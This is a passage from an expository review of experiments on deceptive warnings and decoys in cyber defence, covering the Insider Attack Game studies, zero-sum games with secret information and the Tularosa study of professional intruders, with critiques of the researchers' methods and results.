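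In the group with ordinary warnings, the model's predicted attack rate for a given turn was typically off by four percentage points. The model also reproduced the differences between players, almost half of whom attacked more than 95% of the time. When the researchers gave it the percentage of false warnings, it predicted too few attacks, which suggests that people made little use of that figure. The researchers had revised the model after seeing how people played, so its close fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

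Cranford and colleagues also made the model follow individual players by replacing its memories with each player's own choices and results. It then predicted the player's next choice correctly 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the round. Always predicting an attack would have been right about 79% of the time.

If the model is right, players learn the typical payoff from attacking after a warning, and a bluff they have just called may influence them more than the overall share of false warnings. A model of choices can't confirm this, however, because a player who has accurate beliefs and likes taking risks could make many of the same choices.

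### Adapting the warnings to each player

In *Adaptive Cyber Deception*, Cranford, Aggarwal and colleagues tried to rebuild trust in the warnings when a player stopped obeying them. Every ten turns, their program chose between giving only true warnings and giving the usual mix of true and false ones. Giving only true warnings leaves every unmonitored computer open to attack, so the program did so only if it predicted that the player's renewed trust would prevent enough later attacks to make up for this.

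With 99 players, this reduced attacks but only slightly improved the defender's result. The players attacked more than the model had predicted, so the program gave them more blocks of true warnings, during which they could freely attack unmonitored computers.

About 44% of the players attacked on at least 95% of their turns. They kept attacking even though almost all the warnings the program gave them were true. This is better evidence of a failure to learn than the original experiment provides, because ignoring the warnings now meant giving up many points. At the computer worth 5 points, a player who obeyed only true warnings would gain 320 points in 100 visits, while one who always attacked would gain 140. When asked afterwards about their strategy, almost 23% of this group said they ignored the warnings, and about 10% said they always attacked.

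These players may never have connected the warnings with their losses. Their scores kept rising, so they had little reason to look for a better strategy. The model accurately predicted the attack rate of the other 56%. A real insider might lose his job the first time an analyst caught him, so he would not have dozens of chances to learn which warnings were true.

### Giving fewer warnings

Cooney and colleagues suspected that players stopped taking warnings seriously because they saw so many. In *Warning Time*, Cooney, Vayanos and colleagues (2019) had proposed withholding some true warnings as well as giving false ones. A player who sees no warning then can't be certain that the computer is unmonitored.

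In the simplest version, the defender gives a quarter fewer true warnings and a quarter fewer false ones, so the share that are false doesn't change. This is a bad idea against a perfectly rational attacker. If a third of the computers are monitored and the stakes are equal, he attacks an unmonitored computer on about 42 turns in 100 instead of 33. With these numbers, the change helps the defender only if people obey warnings more often, with their attack rate after a warning falling from about 71% to about 61%.

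Cooney and colleagues found that players did obey more often and that the defender's overall result improved, but by the fourth round she was doing worse than with the original warnings. The researchers also trained two programs on 17,786 decisions that players had made after seeing a warning. In one, the frequency of warnings was the most important predictor of an attack. The other, a neural network, chose how often to warn at each target, giving fewer warnings at risky computers with high rewards and more at safer ones. Against new players, the defender did better with the neural network than with the original warnings in all four rounds.

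An attacker who used Bayes' rule would hold the same belief after a warning whether warnings were common or rare, because the same share of them was false in both cases. The players' response therefore suggests that something besides this belief affected them. Their beliefs may still have been correct, since attacking after a warning was worth nothing on average and any small influence could have changed their choice. They also kept attacking when they saw no warning, which was sensible because, with equal stakes, only one in six of those computers would have been monitored.

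Cooney and colleagues lowered the defender's score for each attack according to how often the attacked computer was unmonitored, whether or not a warning had appeared. The score is therefore a better measure of how often people attacked than of how often they succeeded.

An earlier attempt changed only the rate of false warnings. The program recommended more warnings, players attacked more, and the defender did worse than with the original scheme. The theory roughly predicts this, because any additional warnings had to be false, which made it profitable to attack after a warning.

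### Warnings that go astray

The poachers in Bondi and colleagues' model could miss a drone's lights. In 2023, Cranford, Ou and colleagues added this kind of uncertainty to the Insider Attack Game in *Accounting for Uncertainty in Deceptive Signaling for Cybersecurity*. For 101 players, the program removed 30% of the planned warnings and added a warning on 10% of the turns when none was planned. The uncertainty affected only the warnings, not the defender's ability to detect an attack.

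The defender adjusted her false warnings so that an attack after a visible warning was still worth nothing. With a third of the computers monitored and equal stakes, she would plan false warnings at about 42% of the unmonitored ones, down from 50%. A computer without a visible warning now had almost a one in five chance of being monitored.

Players sometimes lost points when they had seen no warning, although they had been told in the instructions that this couldn't happen. Even so, they kept attacking when they saw no warning and instead attacked less often when they saw one. Cranford and colleagues could reproduce this only by changing their model so that it stored a surprising loss as if a warning had been present.

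That explanation is possible, but the researchers added it after seeing the results. They compared these players with the people in the 2021 study, who saw every warning as planned and earned two cents a point instead of one. No group faced missing warnings under the original scheme, so it is hard to tell whether people were responding to the adjustment, the surprises or the lower pay. The researchers call the defender's utility "lower" than in the earlier study, but don't make clear whether she lost more or less.

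### A zero-sum game in the laboratory

Jacquemet and Koessler (2011), in *Using or Hiding Private Information*, tested zero-sum games of the kind Aumann and Maschler studied, in which one player has a secret. Dozens of volunteers played three versions that called for very different uses of the secret when the game was repeated.

The results broadly followed the theory. Having the secret never hurt the informed players on average, and it was worth less in games with more stages. Its value stayed between the theoretical values for a one-stage game and an infinitely long one. The working paper version of *Using or Hiding Private Information* reports that the exact values matched the theory in most cases, while the later journal version says only that they did not always match.

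The fall in value suggests that the uninformed players learned something from their opponents' moves. If they had learned nothing, the informed players could have used the secret at every stage and kept their advantage. But the value could also have fallen because informed players became more careful as the game grew longer, so the averages alone can't show how well the uninformed players updated.

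Jacquemet and Koessler also found that informed players couldn't quite ignore their secret information when the best strategy was to ignore it completely. A real defender may likewise leak what she knows even when she intends to be silent.

### Professional intruders

The players in the Insider Attack Game were online workers, whereas the attackers in *The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, were professionals whose work includes breaking into networks to test their security. The study varied both whether decoys were present and what participants were told about deception.

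Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analyzed results from 123 participants. Each spent a day working alone on a copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. For two of the four groups, the network also had 50 decoys. These answered scans much as real machines did, but nobody could break into them. One group with decoys and one without read that there might be deception on the network. The last two columns give averages per person. EternalBlue is a well-known method of breaking into Windows machines.

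| Decoys | Told of possible deception | People | Alerts from EternalBlue attacks on real machines | Successful exploits reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35 | 3.87 | 8.4 |
| None | Yes | 28 | 3.82 | 4.8 |
| 50 | No | 30 | 2.90 | 2.3 |
| 50 | Yes | 30 | 0.87 | 1.9 |

The announcement alone had no statistically significant effect. Participants who heard it reported fewer successes, but the groups were small, so the difference could be due to chance or could be a real effect that the test missed. Some people in this group blamed their failures on decoys that did not exist, and one complained that the network was "filled with deception". Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect that an announcement would work better on a real network, where ordinary faults could be mistaken for traps.

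The decoys had a clearer effect. More than half of the commands that named a particular machine were aimed at a decoy. This says little about belief, because an attack on a decoy fails whatever the intruder thinks it is. The better evidence comes from comparing the two groups that faced decoys:

| Behavior towards decoys | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| Average time before first contact | 21 minutes | 12 minutes |
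| Average number of alerts set off | 12,090 | 19,668 |
| People who tried to log in to one | 22 | 11 |

People who received the announcement reached the decoys sooner and scanned more of them, but fewer tried to log in. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the participants were looking for the deception, though they could also have been giving up on each machine sooner. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes. The announcement seems to have made people suspicious without helping them tell decoys from real machines.

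The study can't show whether participants updated by the right amount, because nobody recorded how likely each of them thought it was that a given machine was fake. Its statistical evidence is also weaker than the tables suggest, because the researchers compared the groups on many measures, left out the comparisons that were not significant, and reported several that only just passed the usual threshold. *The Moonraker Study*, by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, found in a smaller setting that deception on individual machines kept people from completing a data theft and left them more confused and surprised. Confusion may slow an intruder down, but it doesn't show which way his beliefs have moved.

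Professional testers are a better stand-in for criminals than online workers, though they had nothing to fear from being caught. They also had one day for work that usually takes more than half of them a week or longer. Every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. A real intruder who heard there might be decoys could move slowly or attack somebody else.
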